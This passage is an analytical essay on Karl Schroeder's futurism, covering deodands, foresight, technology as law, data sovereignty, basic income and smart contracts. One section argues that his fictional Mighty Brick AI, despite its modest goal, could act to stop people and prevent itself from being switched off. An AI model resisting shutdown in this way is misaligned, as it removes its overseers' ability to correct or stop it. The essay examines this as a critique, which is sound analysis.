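His answer was to have many digital versions of reality that communicate with one another, with no single official one. He connected this with Elinor Ostrom, the economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. For a forest, it could mean that a logging firm, an Indigenous community and a university each kept its own records, so a false reading from a broken or dishonest sensor would stand out against the others. This would help less where the parties measure different things, since the firm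 may count timber and the university may count species. A contract either pays out or doesn't, so somebody must still decide in advance whose measure counts.

Schroeder expected the tagging of physical objects to start in industry, to track supply chains and products. Markwell added that hospitals barcode almost every piece of equipment and still don't know where all of it is. A forest is harder to track because most things in it aren't tagged, and many of them move, grow or die.

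### Do nature's interests match ours?

Schroeder offers deodands as an alternative to the "killer robot" picture of AI. His argument builds on his claim that an intelligence is always about something. He told FactorDaily about the Mighty Brick, an AI in his novel *Ashes of Candesce* that thinks it is one particular brick. He said that however intelligent it becomes, its only ambition is for the brick to remain a brick, and he asked whether that was a threat.

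The Mighty Brick, a superhuman AI that is "fiercely protective" of one brick, could be dangerous. People knock down walls, so it would have a reason to stop them and to prevent anyone from switching it off. A modest goal doesn't limit the means an agent will use to secure it. The Mighty Brick is safe only if it also cares about the people around it, or is too weak to do much harm. The argument also assumes that an AI's makers can determine what it takes itself to be. If they could do that reliably, they could probably make many other kinds of AI safe as well.

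He told the 2022 audience that deodands act in their own interests, which turn out to "align pretty closely with ours". He was describing the plot of *Stealing Worlds*, so this alignment is a premise of the novel, not a finding. It is plausible for the Greenbelt, since people and wetlands both do badly when the water is foul, but much less so for a river that floods the plain where a town stands, or a forest that needs to burn. Interests also diverge over time, since humanity as a whole may want a living river in a century while the farmers beside it want irrigation this summer.

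*Ventus* is a story about a system that looks after nature and treats people badly, although Schroeder says it was never really a cautionary tale. In another Lightspeed interview, Vinge cited the novel when he discussed "Digital Gaia", a future in which networked processors throughout the environment wake up. He called it the most alien possibility he had considered and in some ways "the most nervous-making".

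Schroeder's more recent position relies less on nature being friendly. In "Alien Politics", a newsletter from early 2026, he wrote that instead of worrying about superintelligent AI, people should design a political system that "gives standing to the incomprehensible". Standing would let a river's agent argue the river's case. When the river's interests conflict with the town's, a court would still need the power to rule against the agent and enforce the ruling, even if the agent were much cleverer than the judge.

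## How does he think people can anticipate technology and keep control of it?

Schroeder's plans for rivers and forests depend on people building institutions for a technology before they know how it will behave. Foresight should help them do that, but he has given quite different accounts over the years of what foresight can do.

### Scenarios, predictions and steering

In 2006 he described foresight as a craft that groups practise together, without gurus. He told VCTB that it yields "portfolios of alternative possibilities rather than predictions". His example was New Orleans, where the levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. He told VCTB that American disaster planners had written a scenario about such a failure around 1999, but he told Perlmutter and Giesbrecht that a complete plan for it had existed for more than five years. A scenario is much less than a plan, since it describes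 a disaster without saying who should do what about it, and he didn't name the exercise. In both versions nobody consulted the documents when the hurricane came, and if that is right, foreseeing the flood made no difference.

In line with that lesson, he told Newman-Stille a few years later that people already have the technology to reverse global warming. He said the one development they still need is a better way of making decisions and following through on them.

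By 2009 Schroeder wanted to go beyond scenarios, and he told io9 that he hoped to learn research methods and statistics well enough to make rigorous predictions. Five years later he said that anyone who claims to predict the future is crazy or lying. These statements conflict only if a prediction has to be certain. A forecaster can give an event a 70% chance without claiming to know what will happen, and after a hundred such forecasts anyone can check whether about 70 came true. Scenario work also needs some sense of likelihood, because consultants who test a client's strategy against four possible futures have already judged that the countless others matter less.

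In 2014 Schroeder told Kirkus Reviews that foresight is about decisions "in the here and now". He gave Lightspeed an example from his consultancy, where he had suggested storing goods in small containers around a city so that drones could deliver anything within five minutes. A colleague, Jayar La Fontaine, proposed using the empty boots of parked cars and paying their owners a small share. Schroeder had no idea whether anyone would do this. The exercise was to combine two trends, drones and the sharing economy, and see what business became possible.

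In *Karl Schroeder on futurism, augmented reality and the purpose of journalism* (2019), an interview for the newspaper publishers' association WAN-IFRA, Schroeder cited the science fiction writer Larry Niven's rule that writers must predict the traffic jam as well as the car. The traffic jam is a second-order effect, which appears only once many people have adopted the invention.

By March 2020 Schroeder was talking about ways to "steer rather than control the future", which Danaylov lists along with Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety. Danaylov's summary from May lists "why prediction is impossible" and "strangemaking", or learning to see the familiar as strange. In explaining strangemaking to Newman-Stille, Schroeder had said that people save energy by reacting automatically, using fixed categories such as human and nonhuman, and that science fiction blurs these categories so that readers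 have to think again.

In *Scenario Fictions*, a page about his army commissions, Schroeder states Ashby's Law, which says that a control system needs at least as many internal degrees of freedom as the system it models. A thermostat that can only switch a heater on and off can warm a room in winter but can't cool it in a heatwave. *Crisis in Urlia*, which he was hired to write in 2010, applies this law to a new coastal city facing drought, famine, corruption and an unknown disease. Martial law would make the city easier to control by forbidding much of what people do there. Schroeder wanted to know whether soldiers, civilian agencies and the public could cope together without that "radical simplification". Ashby's Law is a good reason to give up on total control, but it applies to steering as well, because a government with too few possible responses can't keep events moving even roughly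 in the direction it wants.

### What can a story test?

Schroeder told Lightspeed that telling a story is "an analytical tool", because writing out a conflict exposes hidden assumptions. For *Crisis in Zefra*, the army gave him papers on new technologies. Each technology seemed to imply one outcome when he considered it alone, but when he put them all into the same story, they affected one another in ways he hadn't expected. He told io9 that the best defence against nearly every new weapon or armoured suit was the smartphone, because people could use it to summon a crowd.

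*Prisoner of Zefra* (McGuire, 2007) quotes a scene in which soldiers learn that unarmed young people are approaching to film them. Major Monet, the operations officer, expects the video to be all over the world in five minutes. Peacekeepers can shoot down a drone, but if they shoot at these people, they may lose the support they came to win. Analysts who review weapons one at a time could easily miss this problem.

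In a story, the author still decides who wins. The army let Schroeder do whatever he wanted with Zefra, and he later wrote that "needless to say, the good guys win". A story can reveal a gap in a plan without showing how often the gap would matter. The army seems to have understood this. In the published version of *Crisis in Zefra* (Schroeder, 2005), it called the story "a single possible future" and ended each part with questions, including whether Zefra was a good representation of future missions.

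An annex by Major Andrew Godefroy describes an older story that is better designed than *Zefra* for testing ideas. In "The Defence of Duffer's Drift" (1905), a young lieutenant dreams that he is defending a river crossing and loses. He applies the lessons in the next dream, loses again, and continues until he wins. Readers can compare one set of choices with another, whereas *Zefra* follows events only once.

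The story is set in 2025, and its small drones and instant battlefield video are now familiar. But in the story, most large African cities have become independent states after the old colonial nation-states collapsed, which hasn't happened. The army never offered the story as a forecast, and Schroeder had to guess at the politics, whereas he could support his gadgets with footnotes to real products and research.

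### Technology is legislation

In *The Tech Locks*, an essay on his novel *Lady of Mazes*, Schroeder argues that a new technology works like a new law. Technologies come in families, and each family brings a way of life. Qiingi Voicewalker, a character in the novel, compares technologies to silverfish because nobody has just one in the house. People can in theory refuse the telephone or the internet, but others adopt them and anyone who refuses falls behind. The technology therefore binds people who never agreed to it, as a law would, though nobody has voted on it.

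In the novel, Qiingi's ancestors drew the family trees of all technologies and built the tech locks, a "meta-technology" that can suppress any of the others. People say how they want to live, and the locks remove whatever would undermine that way of life. Schroeder thinks people's right to choose the technologies around them is more basic than their right to vote.

The comparison of technology with law is strong where people have to keep up with their neighbours. It is less convincing as an explanation of the stress and lack of sleep that Schroeder cites as signs that technology hasn't made life easier. He doesn't show that people were calmer before, or that technology caused the change. Laws also differ from technology in having authors, courts and procedures for repeal. The locks in *Lady of Mazes* serve some of these functions, which gives great power to whoever decides how they classify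 a tool.

To keep out a way of life, the locks would also have to predict almost perfectly which tools would lead to it, but Schroeder had learned from *Zefra* that technologies combine unpredictably. The novel simply assumes the locks can make these predictions. Effects that cross borders are another problem, since a village that bans coal power can still get smoke from the next valley.

He has also drawn opposite conclusions from the slogan. In 2006 he told VCTB that digital publishing would ruin most writers, and that "since technology is legislation, there's not a damn thing we can do about it". But people can change legislation, and the essay says they should be able to change technology too. The biography that Danaylov printed in 2012 is closer to the essay, and says humanity won't control its own destiny until it learns to anticipate and control the effects of new technologies.

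### Who controls the surroundings?

By 2022 Schroeder had a more personal reason for wanting control of technology. In the first half of his conference session, transcribed in OODA Loop's *Science Fiction Writer and Futurist Karl Schroeder on Digital Self-Sovereignty* (2023), he began with the extended mind, the view that people think partly with the objects and people around them. He cited *Cognition in the Wild*, a study of navigation near the shore, in which a ship's crew works out its position with instruments, charts and one another, so no one person does the whole calculation. If the self extends into its surroundings, he argued, whoever controls those surroundings influences who a person is and what they do. He was "terrified" by the idea of a metaverse that replaces all of a person's surroundings, because somebody else would then be replacing half of the self.

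A navigator who moves to another ship uses different charts but remains the same person, so the way a crew thinks doesn't by itself show that the charts are part of anyone. Schroeder could rely on a weaker claim, that surroundings shape memory, habits and beliefs over time. That would still be a good reason to worry about a company that designs all of a person's surroundings. It also makes the danger a matter of degree, since parents, neighbours and town planners shape people too. Nobody could control all of their own surroundings without controlling the other people in them. Schroeder's definition of self-sovereignty allows for this, because it includes making the outside half of the self "accountable" instead of owning it.

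His practical examples mostly concern data. He mentioned Solid, a project by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, in which people keep their medical and financial records in "pods" and decide who may see them. In Schroeder's story "Eminence", a boy accused of theft goes to the police and gives them weeks of location data from his phone. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, lets them get a yes-or-no answer on whether he was at the scene without learning where else he was. The system would need to limit their questions, because police could work out his whole route by asking about every street. The data also shows only where the phone was, and a thief could leave his phone at home.

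These tools protect information about a person but do much less to control what reaches that person, which is the part of the problem that the extended mind raises. Someone whose medical records are secure can still spend all day in surroundings that an advertiser designed.

In 2019 Schroeder told WAN-IFRA that the closer augmented reality came to working, the less he believed in it. He said that players of the phone game Pokémon Go were already having accidents, and that augmented-reality glasses would put always-on cameras on everybody's heads. He also dreaded advertising that covered the natural world and followed people everywhere. Yet at the 2022 session that OODA Loop transcribed, he expected an "explosion" in augmented reality as soon as the glasses worked. He preferred it to virtual worlds because it would help him find a shop or his way back to the airport.

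His own argument suggests that the glasses could be the more intrusive product. A person can leave a virtual world, but someone who relies on an overlay to get around sees someone else's version of the street all day. The Science in The Fiction includes a possible answer in its list of topics: choosing a technology layer could mean choosing one's reality. People would have a real choice only if they could change layers without losing their maps, contacts and work.

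### Robots, incomes and currencies

If machines do most of the work, control also depends on who owns them. In *Lockstep*, corporations may own only single-purpose machines, and only individuals may own robots. Schroeder based this economy on Rome, with robots in place of slaves. People send their robots out to work and keep the profits. When Lightspeed's interviewer asked whether a similar ban might help today, Schroeder answered "Maybe" and called the legal treatment of corporations as individuals "kind of a dodgy concept". The rule might not prevent inequality, because one individual could own a million robots and another none. He came closer to a solution on Twitter, where he wondered about providing a basic income through guaranteed ownership of certain assets.

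He was much surer about basic income itself, which he called "kind of a no-brainer". Firms that no longer need workers still need customers, he reasoned, so society has to keep wealth circulating, perhaps by taxing corporations and paying out the money. He said a Canadian experiment had been "quite successful", but didn't name it or say what it had measured. The need for customers gives firms as a group a reason to want a basic income, but each firm would prefer the others to pay for it. Firms could also switch to selling luxuries to the people who own the robots. The needs of people without work are a stronger reason for a basic income than firms' need for customers.

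Schroeder proposed a currency that redistributes itself without a legislature. A coin that detected a million others in its wallet would classify the wallet as "too crowded" and leave, so that a small fraction of any large fortune moved at random into empty wallets. He discussed the idea again on the Bitcoin Podcast in 2019, according to his own summary. In his story "Eminence", published in Lightspeed, an Indigenous community on Canada's west coast has a successful currency that one character calls the smartest on the planet.

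The rich could get around the coin's design by opening more wallets. Someone with a million coins could put a thousand in each of a thousand wallets, then open empty ones to collect coins that leave other people's wallets. To prevent this, some institution would have to keep a register of which wallets belong to the same person. Somebody also has to decide how many coins are too many for one wallet, and by Schroeder's own thesis that decision is legislation.

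Schroeder has also looked for ways to organise work without money. At the 2022 session he described a courier system from *Stealing Worlds* that a design company had since built. A phone app directs someone who is already going downtown to a locked white briefcase. The case turns transparent when the person shows interest, and delivering it earns points in a live-action game. Devost, the interviewer, thought of a novel in which a crowd gathers the components of a bomb. A courier who saw one component through the case wouldn't know what it was for.

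Ostrom's work on shared resources underlies much of this. Markwell reports that he and Schroeder discussed fractional ownership, in which many people each hold a share, and a "rights economy", in which people lease everything from books to furniture. Fractional owners could vote on the terms of use, while tenants in a rights economy would have to accept whatever terms the software enforced. This would give the landlord much the same power over tenants' surroundings that Schroeder feared from the metaverse.

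### Forecasts that have come due

Schroeder has often made predictions in interviews, despite what he says about prediction, and he gave dates for two of them. In 2014 Lightspeed's interviewer asked whether AI would make judges, juries and lawyers obsolete. Schroeder answered that "in terms of contract law" this was about six months away. He was thinking of Ethereum's smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically, such as by releasing a payment on a set date.

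Makery's *Il est de plus en plus difficile de s'amuser en étant pauvre* (2022) describes a prototype lock from 2015 as the first attempt to use smart contracts in the physical world. Smart contracts have not replaced courts, which still settle contract disputes. Many of these disputes depend on what the parties meant or whether somebody lied, and a program can't decide those questions just by following its rules. Ben Werdmuller, who writes about the internet and society, quotes a critic who says that smart contracts have "no adjudication protocol", so a victim of faulty code has no recourse.

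The other forecast dates from late 2006, when he told VCTB that he didn't expect to be making a living from fiction in twenty years. The twenty years are now up. In June 2025 he told his newsletter readers that paid subscriptions had helped him afford to publish a new book, *Laika's Ghost*, independently. Cheap digital publishing, which he had expected to destroy the trade, gave him a way to bring it out. The subscribers' help suggests book sales alone weren't covering the cost, but it doesn't reveal his income, and he was already consulting when he made the forecast.

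Some of his other predictions are harder to judge. In 2019 he told WAN-IFRA that by the time publishers had carried out a plan for a world dominated by a few platforms, something else would have made those platforms obsolete. Nearly eight years later, Google and Facebook are still very large. In 2022 he said that everything would be "upended in the next few years", which is too vague to check.

NFTs surprised Schroeder in a different way. Markwell reports Schroeder's dismay at having written a book about their positive potential, *Stealing Worlds*, just before grifters discredited them by selling overpriced pictures. In terms of Niven's rule, he predicted the technology but not its consequence, that speculators would become its most visible users.

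### Can code replace trust?

In 2014 Schroeder told Lightspeed that the creation of bitcoin had solved problems of "societal trust, of law, of governments in general". It had solved the narrower problem of letting strangers agree on who holds which coins without relying on a bank, and even then they often depend on other intermediaries. Squires (2022), in *NFTs and web3*, quotes a writer who points out that most applications read the blockchain through services from a handful of companies. Users who think they trust only the code are also trusting those companies.

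Schroeder was more cautious by 2022. He called blockchain a "social technology" because its computers do something similar to people deciding whom to trust. He said that incentives can stand in for trust when trust is missing, as the game's points do for the couriers, but that this is unfortunate "because trust is always a better option". He and Markwell later discussed reputation as a partial remedy. *Lockstep* borrows a similar idea from Promise Theory, a way of building networks in which computers don't trust one another at first and form links according to which ones keep their promises. But a newcomer has no record of keeping promises, so someone still has to take the first risk.

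"Always" is too strong, since a person who trusts a swindler would have done better with a binding contract. But deserved trust covers situations that nobody thought to write into the code. Schroeder had made this point in *Crisis in Zefra* in 2005. Near the end, an old man asks Major Monet for twenty dollars for a bag of curry, twice his online price, explaining that his website is down and he has a son at university in Casablanca. A smart contract could have handled the payment but couldn't have confirmed that the son existed. Monet decides that "trust had to start somewhere" and pays.
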